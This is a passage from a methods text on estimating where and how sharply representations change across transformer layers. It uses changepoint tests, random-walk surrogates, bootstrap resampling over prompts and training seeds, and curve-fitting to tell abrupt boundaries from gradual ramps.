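To build a *random-walk surrogate*, the researcher keeps the length of each layer's update in the trained model, replaces its direction with a random one, and adds the updates up in sequence, starting from the real embedding. The researcher then analyses the surrogate in the same way as the model, and repeats the process 1,000 times to see how often a sum of unrelated updates produces a step as large and narrow as the real one. A stricter version adds up the model's actual updates in a random order, so the surrogate ends at the same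 final vector as the model.

Even an idealised surrogate, in which all updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, produces a profile that looks like a short phase of rapid change followed by a long stable one. The sum of l updates has a length proportional to √l, so, ignoring the embedding, the cosine similarity between layers l and l + 1 is √(l/(l + 1)). This is 0.71 at layer 1, 0.89 at layer 4 and 0.98 at layer 31.

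Blayney and colleagues observed this effect in looped models with random weights. In one design, the model's state appeared to converge when measured by cosine similarity, but the residual stream was growing without limit, so each update became smaller relative to it. Plotting the length of the vectors alongside their similarity would reveal the problem.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses the decline in similarity with distance between layers to estimate how many statistically distinguishable states a model passes through. For L layers with updates at right angles to one another, the estimate is 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers, 1.98 for 96, and always below 2. A low count in a deep model is therefore not evidence that training has organised the layers into one or two stages.

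In another control, Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the layers before calculating their measures. Neighbouring layers resemble each other in any residual network, and shuffling destroys that resemblance. The control is therefore weak, since even a random walk would look more orderly than a shuffled copy of itself.

Economists have studied how random walks can produce false breaks. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, analysed a standard method for estimating the date at which a time series changes. The method is reliable under very general conditions, but it can report a break near the middle of a series that has none if the series is *integrated*, meaning that it accumulates random shocks as a random walk does. Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved mathematically why this happens.

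Part of the reason is that two flat levels can account for 75 per cent of the variance in a straight line when the line is split in the middle, which is the best place to split it. A random walk often drifts far enough for its earlier and later values to differ in a similar way.

A residual stream also accumulates updates, so many quantities calculated from it will drift with depth. A researcher who fits a two-level model to a drifting profile should expect a break near the middle even if the transformer has no boundary, and should compare the fit with fits to random-walk surrogates. Several published boundaries lie near the middle, including the one that Csordás and colleagues describe in Llama 3.1 70B. They did not rely on this kind of break estimator, so the economists' result does not refute their finding.

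### Models with known boundaries as positive controls

Failing to find a boundary means little unless the procedure can detect one known to exist. Researchers can test this on a transformer whose weights they have written by hand or compiled from a program. Tracr, for example, compiles programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. Suppose the program counts how often the last word has appeared, with attention gathering the matching words in layer 3 and the MLP converting the result into a number in layer 4. The accuracy of a probe for the count should then jump at layer 4. Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

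Some trained models have divisions built into their design. *DepthBench* (2026) compares several ways of connecting layers, including Block AttnRes, which groups layers into blocks. It measured the angle between representations at different depths and found that the representations changed smoothly within each block and sharply between blocks. In the standard design, the representations became smoother and more alike in the deeper layers. A good procedure should find the boundaries between blocks in Block AttnRes. The standard model is not a true negative control, because it may have learned boundaries too.

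In a looped model, the boundaries between stages repeat. Many looped models have opening layers called the *prelude*, a block of layers that runs several times, and closing layers called the *coda*. If the prelude had two layers and a four-layer block ran eight times, a new pass would begin after layers 2, 6, 10 and so on, counting each repeated layer separately. Blayney and colleagues plotted how widely each layer spreads its attention, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (evenly over all available tokens). In a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, the score settled into the same cycle on each pass. A sound procedure should recover the length of that cycle.

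The boundary is easier to see in Ouro, a looped model without a prelude or coda. On later passes, its early layers move the representation away from a next-token prediction and its later layers move it back, so logit-lens accuracy falls and then recovers within the pass.

The design fixes where each pass starts, but it doesn't guarantee an abrupt change there, because the last layer of one pass and the first of the next could behave alike. The number of passes also matters, because Ouro's stages drift when it runs for more passes than it did in training. In looped models that settle into a steady cycle, a given layer should produce nearly the same value on successive late passes, and any remaining difference estimates the measurement noise.

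Researchers can also add a step of known size to random-walk surrogates and count how often their procedure finds it at the right layer. This shows how small a boundary the procedure can detect. Suppose it finds a 3-bit drop in KL divergence in 95 of 100 surrogates, but a 1-bit drop in only 20. If it then finds nothing in the real model, a 3-bit step is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a 1-bit step.

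## Estimating the layer of change and its confidence interval

Once a researcher has a depth profile and suitable controls, they can estimate where the profile changes and how far off that estimate could be. Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they often need to date a change in an economy from quarterly figures. Their methods can be applied to layers instead of dates, but they work best on series much longer than a few dozen layers.

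### Fitting a single step

The simplest changepoint model has one level up to some layer τ and another level after it:

y_l = a + e_l for l ≤ τ

y_l = b + e_l for l > τ

Here y_l is the value of the profile at layer l, a and b are the two levels, and e_l is the difference between y_l and the level for that layer. To estimate τ by least squares, the researcher tries each layer as the last one before the break. For each candidate, the best values of a and b are the averages of the profile values on either side of the break. The researcher squares the difference between each value and the average for its side, adds the squares to get the *residual sum of squares* (RSS), and chooses the candidate with the smallest RSS.

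Suppose the scores at the 12 layers of a model are 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.13, 0.11, 0.15, 0.62, 0.70, 0.69, 0.73, 0.71 and 0.75. A break after layer 6 gives averages of 0.117 and 0.700 and an RSS of 0.012. A break after layer 5 puts the 0.15 in the upper group, which raises the RSS to 0.270. A break after layer 7 puts the 0.62 in the lower group, for an RSS of 0.222. The least-squares estimate is therefore a break after layer 6. Since layer 7 is the first at the new level, a report should state which of the two layers it calls the boundary.

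Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends plotting the RSS against the candidate date. A sharp V means the break date can be estimated precisely. In his example from US economic data, the plot for the growth rate had no clear minimum, which is consistent with a weak break or none, while the plot for the variance of growth had a sharp V in 1983. In the 12-layer example, the RSS is about 20 times higher on either side of the minimum. But some layer always has the smallest RSS, even if the profile is pure noise, so the researcher also has to test whether there is a break.

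### Why searching needs a stricter test

For each candidate, the F statistic compares the fit of two levels with the fit of one:

F(τ) = (RSS_0 − RSS_τ) / (RSS_τ / (L − 2))

where RSS_0 is the residual sum of squares around a single level and L is the number of layers. In the example RSS_0 is 1.033, so F is 828 for a break after layer 6. A researcher who had named layer 6 in advance could compare this with the ordinary critical value at the 5 per cent level, which is 4.96 for 12 layers and about 3.84 for a very long series.

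A researcher who found layer 6 by searching needs the *sup-F test*, which compares the largest F among all the candidates with a higher critical value, because testing many candidates makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large F. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives critical values for long series. For a change in one parameter, such as the level, the 5 per cent value is 3.79 if the only candidate is the midpoint, 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70 per cent of the series, and 9.71 if it covers the middle 90 per cent. A researcher who searched the middle 70 per cent but used the ordinary value of 3.84 would find a break in about 40 per cent of long series that have none.

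Hansen repeats the usual advice to leave out the first and last 15 per cent of the series because estimates near the ends are unreliable. In a 32-layer model this leaves layers 5 to 27, so the test cannot find a boundary after layer 2 or just before the output.

A significant F is also weak evidence about the exact layer. In the 12-layer example, every candidate from layer 4 to layer 8 has an F above 8.68. A significant F doesn't show that the change is abrupt either, because the sup-F test often rejects the null hypothesis on a steady ramp.

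The published critical values can fail even in series with many more observations than any transformer has layers. Hansen tested about 200 quarters of US growth and got a statistic of 27, with a p-value of 0.008. When he simulated series without a break, using the sample's residuals to set the size of the noise, the p-value rose to 0.106. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's values perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent, so that each value stays close to the one before. They also recommend using critical values from simulated data.

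Depth profiles are usually persistent too, so random-walk surrogates give a better critical value. The researcher runs the same search on 1,000 surrogates and records the largest F in each. If 30 of these values are at least as large as the real model's, the p-value is about 0.03.

### Several breaks, or none

A search for one break can miss a stage in the middle of a model. Suppose a 12-layer profile is 1 for four layers, 0 for the next four, and 1 again for the last four, much as effective rank might fall in the middle of a model and then recover. The best single break has an RSS of 2.0, compared with 2.67 for no break, so the largest F is only 3.3, even though two breaks fit the profile perfectly. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, give this pattern, with equal first and third levels, as an example of a change that is hard to detect with single-break tests.

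Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the least-squares method to several breaks. Trying every combination becomes slow in a long series, and three breaks in a 32-layer model can already fall in 4,495 ways. But 32 layers contain only 528 different runs of consecutive layers. The Bai-Perron method calculates the RSS of each run once and then builds the best overall fit from them:

B(t, m) = min over s of [ B(s, m − 1) + RSS(s + 1, t) ]

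B(t, m) is the lowest possible RSS for layers 1 to t with m breaks, and RSS(s + 1, t) is the RSS of the last run, from layer s + 1 to layer t. The researcher also sets a minimum length for each run so that a single odd layer cannot count as a stage.

Minimizing the RSS cannot determine the number of breaks, because an extra break never makes the fit worse. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a *double maximum test*, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, and they consider a limit of five enough for most purposes. If the test finds no evidence of a break, the estimate is zero breaks. Otherwise, the researcher tests whether one more break improves the fit significantly, and keeps adding breaks until the improvement is no longer significant. Skipping the double maximum test and adding breaks one at a time from zero can end the search too early. In the profile with a low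 middle stage, the search would stop at zero because a single break improves the fit so little.

Another approach is to minimise the RSS plus a fixed penalty for each break. The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In the first 12-layer example, one break lowers the RSS by 1.02, so the break would be kept with a penalty of 0.5 but not with a penalty of 1.5. As with other thresholds, the researcher can set the penalty using negative controls.

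*The Ignition Index* (2026) used PELT, a penalised search that can return zero breaks, to look for breaks during training rather than across layers. It measured an index at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. The search found one break in Pythia-410M, at training step 256, where the average of the index rose from 39.6 to 66.0, and none in Pythia-1.4B. With only 19 points, the search could have missed a moderate break in the larger model.

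### Testing a break on the data that revealed it

If a researcher searches for the layer where the two sides of a profile differ most, then runs an ordinary t-test on the difference, the p-value will be too small. The t-test assumes that the researcher chose the layer without looking at the data, but the researcher chose it because the difference there was large.

Hyun, G'Sell and Tibshirani (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems*, simulated 100 points with one real break, at point 50. They set their algorithm to find two breaks, and it returned points 11 and 50. An ordinary test gave small p-values for both, even though the break at point 11 was false. Hyun, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms with Application to Copy Number Variation*, found the same problem in measurements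 along a human chromosome, where a separate laboratory method had confirmed only one of two detected breaks. The ordinary p-value for the false break was 0.0005. Two corrected tests gave 0.050 and 0.027, neither of which is significant at the 5 per cent level after allowing for two tests.

The correction is called *post-selection inference*. Carrington and Fearnhead (2024), in *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints*, define the corrected p-value as

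p = Pr(T ≥ T_obs | the information used to choose the test)

where T is the test statistic, such as the size of the difference across the break, and T_obs is its observed value. In effect, the researcher imagines many data sets with no real change near the chosen layer and keeps only those in which the search would still have chosen it. The p-value is the share of these in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. An ordinary test compares the difference with all the imagined data sets, including the many in which nobody would have tested that layer.

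The correction makes real breaks harder to detect, especially if it holds more of the data fixed than it needs to. Carrington and Fearnhead reduce this loss by fixing only the data outside a window around the break and the average of the data inside it. *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (Duy, Toda and colleagues, 2020) gives the correction for searches of the Bai-Perron type. In its simulated example, the search returned six breaks, two of them false. One false break had an ordinary p-value of 0.001, below the threshold of 0.008 for six tests, but a corrected p-value of 0.025. All four real breaks remained significant after the correction.

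These methods need a separate estimate of how the errors vary and how they are correlated. Duy and colleagues note that researchers usually get it from sequences known to have no break. An untrained transformer may be unsuitable for this because its layers can make much smaller changes than a trained model's. The estimated errors would then be too small, and so would the p-values.

A simpler remedy is to split the prompts, using 500 to choose a layer and another 500 to test the difference at that layer. Since the second half had no part in the choice, an ordinary test is valid. Carrington and Fearnhead point out that splitting leaves less data for both steps, but this matters less when more prompts are easy to get.

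Splitting the prompts has a serious limitation because both halves go through the same trained model, so any gradual drift in its profile will appear in both. The held-out half can show that the difference was not a fluke of the first 500 prompts, but a profile that drifts without a boundary would pass the same test. Ruling out drift requires surrogates or other training runs.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used the same data to locate a transition and to test whether it was real. They studied false answers from Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer Google model. At each layer they measured how far the model's internal features for an answer lay from the average for true answers, then calculated the gap in this distance between false and true answers. They defined the "transition zone" as starting at the first of three layers in a row where the gap grows and ending where the gap is largest,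 which gave layers 23 to 35. They then found that the gap was larger inside the zone than before it (p < 0.001) and took this as strong evidence of a genuine shift. But they had chosen the zone because the gap grew there, so the test was almost certain to find a larger gap inside it.

### Why textbook intervals fail across layers

Hansen gives a standard formula for the confidence interval of a break date. For a change in level with independent errors, the 95 per cent interval is

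τ̂ ± 11.0 × σ² / (b − a)²

where τ̂ is the estimated break and σ² is the variance of the errors. In the 12-layer example, σ² is 0.0012 and the squared jump is 0.34, so the interval extends 0.04 layers either side of layer 6. A break can only fall between whole layers, so an interval this narrow amounts to a claim of certainty. The formula comes from a theory of small breaks in long series, where the possible dates are so close together that they are almost continuous.

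Correlation between neighbouring layers causes a larger error. If a profile jumps by 1 and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval extends 2.75 layers either side. If each error instead has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the correct interval is nine times wider. It then extends about 25 layers either side, which covers nearly every layer of a 32-layer model. The researcher would also have to estimate the correlation from 32 values, too few for a reliable estimate.

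Economists disagree about these intervals even for long series. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller argued that the standard formula gives intervals that are too narrow when breaks are small or moderate, and proposed a different method. Hansen applied both to the 1983 break in the variance of US growth. The standard 90 per cent interval ran from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983, while the Elliott-Müller interval ran from late 1980 to late 1993. Casini and Perron report that Elliott-Müller intervals come closest to the stated coverage but can include the whole sample even when the break is large.

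Casini and Perron explain that as a time series gets longer, the estimated break approaches the correct fraction of the series' length, but the error in dates does not shrink to zero. By the same reasoning, tripling the number of layers in a model would improve the estimate of the break's relative depth, but not of the layer where it occurs.

Errors in a depth profile also differ from those in economic data, which are mostly noise. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the noise from a depth profile, so its departures from two flat levels are mostly real differences between layers. In the example, the value of 0.62 at layer 7, below the later values of about 0.7, could be a real feature of the model that would reappear with new prompts. The variance of such departures is therefore a poor guide to how far the estimated layer would move with other prompts.

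### Resampling prompts as whole curves

The *bootstrap* measures how much the estimated layer of change varies with the choice of prompts. It repeats the analysis on random samples of the collected prompts, which stand in for all the prompts the researcher could have used.

1. Store one curve per prompt, with a value for every layer.
2. Draw as many prompts as there were originally, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each prompt's curve whole.
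3. Average the chosen curves and repeat the entire search for a break, including the decision about whether there is one.
4. Do this 2,000 times and count how often the break falls at each layer, and how often the search finds none.
5. Report the full distribution and the smallest set of layers that contains at least 95 per cent of the results.

Resampling each prompt's whole curve preserves the correlation between neighbouring layers without requiring an estimate of it, whereas resampling each layer separately would destroy it. If several prompts come from the same document or template, the researcher should resample documents or templates instead, because related prompts carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Tokens from the same text are also related, so a million tokens from 1,000 texts count as 1,000 resampling units.

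Suppose the break falls after layer 18 in 71 per cent of resamples, after layer 19 in 20 per cent, after layer 17 in 6 per cent and after layer 20 in 2 per cent, with no break in the remaining 1 per cent. The 95 per cent set is layers 17 to 19, which account for 97 per cent of resamples. Because the break can only fall after a whole layer, the total will rarely be exactly 95 per cent.

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of check on their transition zone by making 1,000 resamples, each with 1,440 answers drawn with replacement from their 1,800. The zone started at layer 23 in nearly every resample. They report that it ended at layer 36.3, plus or minus 1.9, but their other figures imply that it ended at layer 35 in 681 resamples and at layer 39 in the other 319, and never at the reported average. The gap between false and true answers probably has two peaks of almost equal height, which a list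 of results by layer would have shown.

Some published bootstraps estimate the uncertainty in a measure's value at each layer, not in the location of a break. *CAST* (2025) drew 20 resamples from 2,000 text sequences and plotted 95 per cent bands of this kind for eight measures. Twenty resamples are too few to estimate the edges of a 95 per cent interval well. A "compression bottleneck" at layers 3 to 6 appeared in every resample, and the paper concludes that such patterns are fundamental properties of the architectures. Resampling text cannot establish this, because every resample goes through the same trained weights.

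### When each prompt has its own break

The procedure above locates a break in the average curve, which can change gradually even if the curve for every prompt changes abruptly. For example, if the prompts' break layers have a standard deviation of 3, the average curve has a transition width of about 7.7 layers.

Economists call a collection of parallel series, such as 50 states observed over the same months, a *panel*. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund, 2021) describes methods that search for breaks at dates common to every series. If prompts are the series and layers are the dates, these methods can combine evidence from thousands of noisy curves. But they assume that all prompts share a boundary, which is often what the researcher wants to test. Their critical values are also reliable only for long series, so using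 many prompts doesn't make up for having few layers.

A *random-changepoint model* lets each prompt have its own break. For prompt i,

y_il = a_i + d_i × [l > τ_i] + e_il

τ_i = μ + v_i

where the bracket equals 1 after layer τ_i and 0 up to it. The prompt's starting level is a_i and its jump is d_i. The average break layer is μ, and v_i is the prompt's departure from it. The model estimates both μ and the spread of the v_i from all the prompts together. A researcher can also let a share of the prompts have no break, in which case that share becomes one of the results.

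If a step is fitted to each prompt separately, the standard deviation of the estimated break layers will exaggerate how much the true break layer varies between prompts, because each estimate has its own error. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 3.6 layers and a typical error of 2, the true spread is √(3.6² − 2²), or about 3. A random-changepoint model makes this correction as part of the fit, and pulls the estimates for noisy prompts towards the average. Researchers often fit such models by Bayesian methods, which measure the uncertainty directly by giving a probability for each possible break layer.

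### One trained model or the training recipe

Repeating the training recipe with a different *training seed*, the random choice of initial weights and data order, could put the boundary elsewhere. The model above needs one more term to allow for this:

τ_si = μ + u_s + v_si

Here s labels the training run, and u_s is the amount by which that run's average break layer differs from the average for the recipe.

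Suppose 1,000 prompts in one trained model have break layers with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of their average is 3/√1000, or 0.095, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 0.2 layers either side of the average. Now suppose the researcher trains ten models with different seeds, and their average break layers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√10, or 0.47. With only ten runs, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval extends about 1.1 layers either side.

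| | One model, 1,000 prompts | Ten training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Prompts | Training runs |
| Standard deviation of break layers | 3 | 1.5 |
| 95 per cent interval | ± 0.2 layers | ± 1.1 layers |
| What the interval describes | The average break layer in this trained model | The average break layer for the training recipe |

Both intervals are correct, but the first is badly misleading about the recipe. With these numbers, an interval of 0.2 layers around one model's average would contain the recipe's average only about one time in ten. More prompts would make this worse, because with 100,000 prompts the first interval would shrink to 0.02 layers while the second would stay at about 1.1. Training 20 models instead of ten would narrow the second to 0.7.

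Neither interval gives the range to expect for the boundary in a newly trained model or for a single prompt. For a new model, that range is about 3.6 layers either side of the average, because it includes the full variation between runs. For prompts within one model, the middle 95 per cent of break layers would span roughly 12 layers if they follow a normal distribution.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an earlier transformer language model, with different seeds. They also developed the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which separately draws training runs and test examples, both with replacement, and averages over both. For a depth profile, the researcher would draw the seeds first, then use one new sample of prompts for all of them and estimate the break layer in each.

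They used the method to compare two ways of reducing gender bias. One was to train existing models further on text with swapped pronouns, and the other was to train new models on such text from the start. The second appeared to leave less bias, but resampling both seeds and examples gave a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, and resampling only the examples gave 0.053. Ignoring either source of variation would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

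The measure of bias also varied between seeds in the original models, from 0.1 to 0.7, although their accuracy on the task was similar, at about 63 per cent. Models that perform similarly overall may therefore still differ between seeds in other properties, such as the location of a boundary.

The proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap covers averages over test examples. If a researcher estimates each prompt's break layer separately, the average of those layers qualifies. The break in an average curve does not, because a tiny change in the data can make it jump to another layer. A researcher who uses that break should check on simulated profiles how often the interval contains the true layer.

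With few seeds, the bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow. For the ten seeds in the example, it would give about 0.9 layers either side instead of 1.1. The problem is worse with three seeds. The correct multiplier is then 4.3, so a standard deviation of 1.5 layers gives an interval of 3.7 layers either side. Three seeds can still be informative if they agree closely. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) estimated when induction heads appear during training by fitting connected straight lines to a curve. Their results came from a single seed, so they repeated six of their training set-ups with two more seeds each. The intervals were narrow because the three runs gave similar answers.

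Training a large model ten times is beyond most research budgets. Even for small BERT models, Sellam and colleagues needed about four and a half days per model on 16 specialised chips. Researchers can instead use public sets of repeated training runs, such as the MultiBERTs for BERT or PolyPythias for small Pythia models.

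## Distinguishing an abrupt change from a gradual one

A significant changepoint does not show that a change is abrupt. Suppose a profile rises by exactly 1 at every layer of a 12-layer model, from 1 to 12, so that no layer differs from any other. Its total sum of squares around the mean is 143. The best-fitting step breaks after layer 6, with levels of 3.5 and 9.5, and explains 108 of the 143, or about 75 per cent. The F statistic is

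F = 108 / (35 / 10) ≈ 31

which is far above the sup-F critical value of 8.68. Every candidate break from layer 3 to layer 9 exceeds that value too. Adding layers makes the problem worse. A straight line over 32 layers gives an F of about 90, even though each layer now contributes a smaller share of the total rise.

The test rejects even for a ramp because it compares a step only with no change at all. Boutahar (2018), in *Testing for change in mean of heteroskedastic time series*, proved for a related test that the statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer, whether the mean jumps or follows a smooth curve. In simulations with 100 observations, that test detected an abrupt change 98.8 per cent of the time and a smooth change with a transition width of about 22 observations 98.4 per cent of the time.

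A researcher can't tell whether a change is abrupt or gradual from which test detects it. Hudecová and Kirch (2025), in *Detection of Mean Changes in Partially Observed Functional Data*, simulated sequences of 80 curves whose average began to rise linearly at the midpoint. A test designed for abrupt changes detected the rise in 94.9 per cent of the sequences, and a test designed for linear changes detected it in 96.1 per cent. When the rise began three quarters of the way through, the abrupt-change test did slightly better, detecting it in 71.9 per cent of sequences against 68.8 per cent for the linear-change test.

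### Fitting curves that can be sharp or gradual

A better approach is to fit several shapes to the same profile and estimate the width of the change. Four are enough for most profiles: a step, a straight line, a broken line (flat, then sloping, then flat again) and a logistic curve,

y_l = a + b / (1 + exp(−(l − t) / s))

where a is the starting level, b the total change, t the layer at the midpoint and s the spread of the change across layers. The curve completes 10 per cent of its change at t − 2.20s and 90 per cent at t + 2.20s, so its transition width is 4.39s. The width of a broken line is 0.8 times the distance between its two bends. Both curves approach a step when the width is small and a straight line when it is large, so the data determine the width. The step and the straight line assume an answer, but they are useful for comparison.

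Aoyama and colleagues took the first bend in their three-segment line as the point in training when induction heads emerged. The distance from that bend to the second would measure how abruptly the heads appeared, which the location of a single bend can't show.

The table compares the four shapes on the straight-line profile and on the 12-layer profile from the least-squares discussion, which jumps from 0.15 at layer 6 to 0.62 at layer 7.

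| Fitted shape | Values to estimate | Variation left unexplained, straight-line profile | Variation left unexplained, 12-layer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 3 | 24.5% | 1.2% |
| Straight line | 2 | 0% | 18.3% |
| Broken line | 4 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Logistic curve | 4 | Close to 0% | 0.3% |

In the 12-layer example, the residual sum of squares is 0.012 for the step and 0.189 for the straight line. Although this profile clearly jumps, the straight line still explains 82 per cent of its variation. Similarly, the step explained 75 per cent of the variation in the earlier profile, which clearly has no jump. A high share of explained variation is therefore weak evidence for either shape until the researcher has also fitted the other.

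The logistic curve and the broken line fit more closely, with a residual of about 0.003, but they also have more values to adjust. A common way to allow for this is the corrected Akaike information criterion,

AICc = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of layers and k the number of estimated values, including the variance of the errors. Lower is better. The straight line scores −41, the step −69, and the logistic curve and broken line −78. Because the criterion assumes independent errors, which depth profiles rarely have, a researcher should check on simulated ramps and steps how large a difference is convincing.

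The comparison rules out a straight line. The fitted logistic curve has an s of 0.23, which gives a width of only 1.0 layer, and the broken line gives the same width, so the change is complete within about one layer. The step scores worse than these two fits because it allows no intermediate values, while the profile at layer 7 is still a little below its final level.

The logistic width can be misleading if the profile never levels off. A logistic curve can approximate a straight line by placing its two levels far above and below the data, which makes the width, 4.39s, larger than the number of layers in the model. In that case the researcher should measure the width directly from the profile. For a straight line from layer 1 to layer 12, this width is 8.8 layers.

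### Why steepness is a poor summary

*The Ignition Index* fits the same logistic curve to probe accuracy across layers, but reports the steepness β = 1/s. It uses AICc to compare the curve with a straight line and a step. The paper sensibly treats the profile as consistent with both a graded change and a true step unless the step's AICc is at least 4 points lower than that of either alternative.

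The fitted steepness, β, is harder to interpret. The paper capped it at 300, and 116 of 504 fits (23 per cent) reached the cap. Most of these came from inputs in which at least 80 per cent of the content words had been masked, so the probes performed near chance. A flat profile has no transition, so its fitted steepness is arbitrary. Before estimating a width, researchers should confirm that the total change b is clearly different from zero.

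Averaging makes this worse, because one extreme steepness can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose one fit has a steepness β at the cap of 300 and another has a β of 0.44, which corresponds to a ramp 10 layers wide. Their average β is 150, which corresponds to a width of 0.03 layers, but their average width is 5 layers. The paper has a similar discrepancy for Gemma 2 2B, where the average β of 204 corresponds to a width of 0.02 but the listed width is 3.8. The paper also defines width as a number of layers in one place and in normalised units in another. Reporting the distribution of widths in layers would avoid both problems.

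### The finest resolution is one layer

A depth profile has no values between layers, so it can't distinguish a very narrow change from a slightly less narrow one. Consider two logistic curves centred halfway between layers 6 and 7, one 0.1 layers wide and the other 0.44. They differ by less than 1 per cent of the total change at every measured layer. A fitted width of 0.02 layers therefore means only that the change was complete within one layer.

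*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a sharp phase transition at layer 4 of a model trained to solve puzzles. The paper trained 243 probes to read the state of the puzzle at one layer and tested them at the others. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those trained on layers 4 to 7 were almost perfect throughout that range. The paper also concludes that the model's representation of the puzzle is absent before layer 4. The data fit a sharp transition, at least for the score used, which counted only exact matches. The claim that the representation is absent needs more evidence, because a probe trained on layer 3 could fail at layer 4 if the same information were stored in a different direction. Testing that claim requires measuring how well a layer-3 probe works at layer 3, preferably with a continuous score.

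Measuring the residual stream after attention and again after the MLP shows which part of a layer made the change. If the score in the 12-layer example rose from 0.15 to 0.17 after attention in layer 7 and reached 0.62 after the MLP, the MLP produced almost all of the increase. Lombardo and colleagues compare the sizes of the attention and MLP contributions in each of their three phases.

It is safer to estimate the width of the change from the values after complete layers and use the extra half-layer values only to locate the change within a layer. Attention and the MLP do different work, so a score could rise a little at every MLP and stay flat at every attention step. This steady ramp would look like a staircase when plotted in half-layers. Some models, including the Pythia family, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input. Their MLPs never receive the state after attention,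 so the half-layer value measures attention's contribution rather than a step in the computation.

Lombardo and colleagues smoothed each profile with a Gaussian curve before locating its two breakpoints. The curve had a standard deviation of two layers, which would turn a perfect step into a ramp about five layers wide. The breakpoints also moved by one to three layers when they changed the number of directions in the analysis. The method can show roughly where the three phases lie, but it can't show whether the boundaries between them are sharp.

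### Setting the limit in advance

An estimated width needs an uncertainty interval and a limit to judge it against. Bastian and Dette (2025) offer a model from climate research in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*. They argue that when a series is always changing a little, the useful test is whether the change exceeds a threshold that matters in practice, such as the Paris Agreement's figure of 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming. Their null hypothesis is that the deviation stays within this threshold, not that it is zero.

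Before seeing the profile, the researcher could require a sharp boundary to be less than two layers wide. Two layers is a reasonable limit because one layer is the finest possible resolution and a real step may have a slightly rounded corner, as at layer 7 in the example. The data support a sharp boundary only if the whole interval for the width lies below two layers. If the whole interval lies above two, the change is gradual, and if it includes two, the result is undecided. Failing to reject a step is not enough, because a noisy profile with few layers is consistent with almost any shape.

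The 12-layer example passes. If its departures from the fitted curve are independent errors, the 95 per cent interval contains every width whose best-fitting logistic curve has a residual sum of squares below 0.0055, which gives a range of 0 to about 1.4 layers. The lower end is 0 because the profile has no measurements between layers, so a report might describe the interval as "at most 1.4 layers".

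For a real model, the researcher can resample whole prompts as before, refit the logistic curve each time and take the middle 95 per cent of the widths as the interval. Fits in which the width shrinks to zero should be recorded as "under one layer" and kept, since discarding them would exclude the sharpest cases. Bastian and Dette also note that when no threshold is obvious, a researcher can report which thresholds the test would reject. For a boundary, the researcher can likewise report the upper end of the interval, so that readers can apply a different limit, such as one or four layers. Whether the same limit suits a much deeper model depends on how width changes with model size.

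### How averaging hides sharp steps

All these estimates describe the curve to which the researcher fits them, which is usually an average over prompts. Suppose every prompt changes completely within one layer, but the location varies from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 3 layers. At layer l, the average curve has completed the share of its change that equals the proportion of prompts that have already stepped:

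share completed = Φ((l − μ) / 3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches 10 per cent at 1.28 × 3 layers before the mean and 90 per cent at the same distance after it, so the width is 2.56 × 3, or 7.7 layers.

Token frequency can produce this kind of variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided tokens into frequency bands and used the logit lens to find the layer at which the prediction converged. Low-frequency tokens converged later in all five Pythia models tested. The delay also appeared with a tuned lens, where the gap between the least and most frequent tokens was 0.73 to 1.25 times as large as with the logit lens. An average over ordinary text therefore combines transitions at different depths. Plotting each frequency band separately would remove this source of blur, but not the variation within each band.

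The same effect occurs in training curves. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt improvements at different times. They separated the loss by example and then by direction in the model's weight space. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, clustering the loss curves of individual examples revealed groups based on digit position. Separating the loss by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit.

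Their second step raises the possibility that a single prompt's profile is also an average, for example if the model resolves grammar at layer 10 and meaning at layer 20. But splitting a depth profile by direction can produce a misleading jump. In many models, the updates are nearly at right angles to the residual stream, so a researcher could choose a direction that matches one layer's update. The projection onto that direction would jump at that layer even if the model refined its prediction evenly. The directions must therefore come from other data or from a stated hypothesis about what the model computes.

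### Fitting and aligning individual prompts

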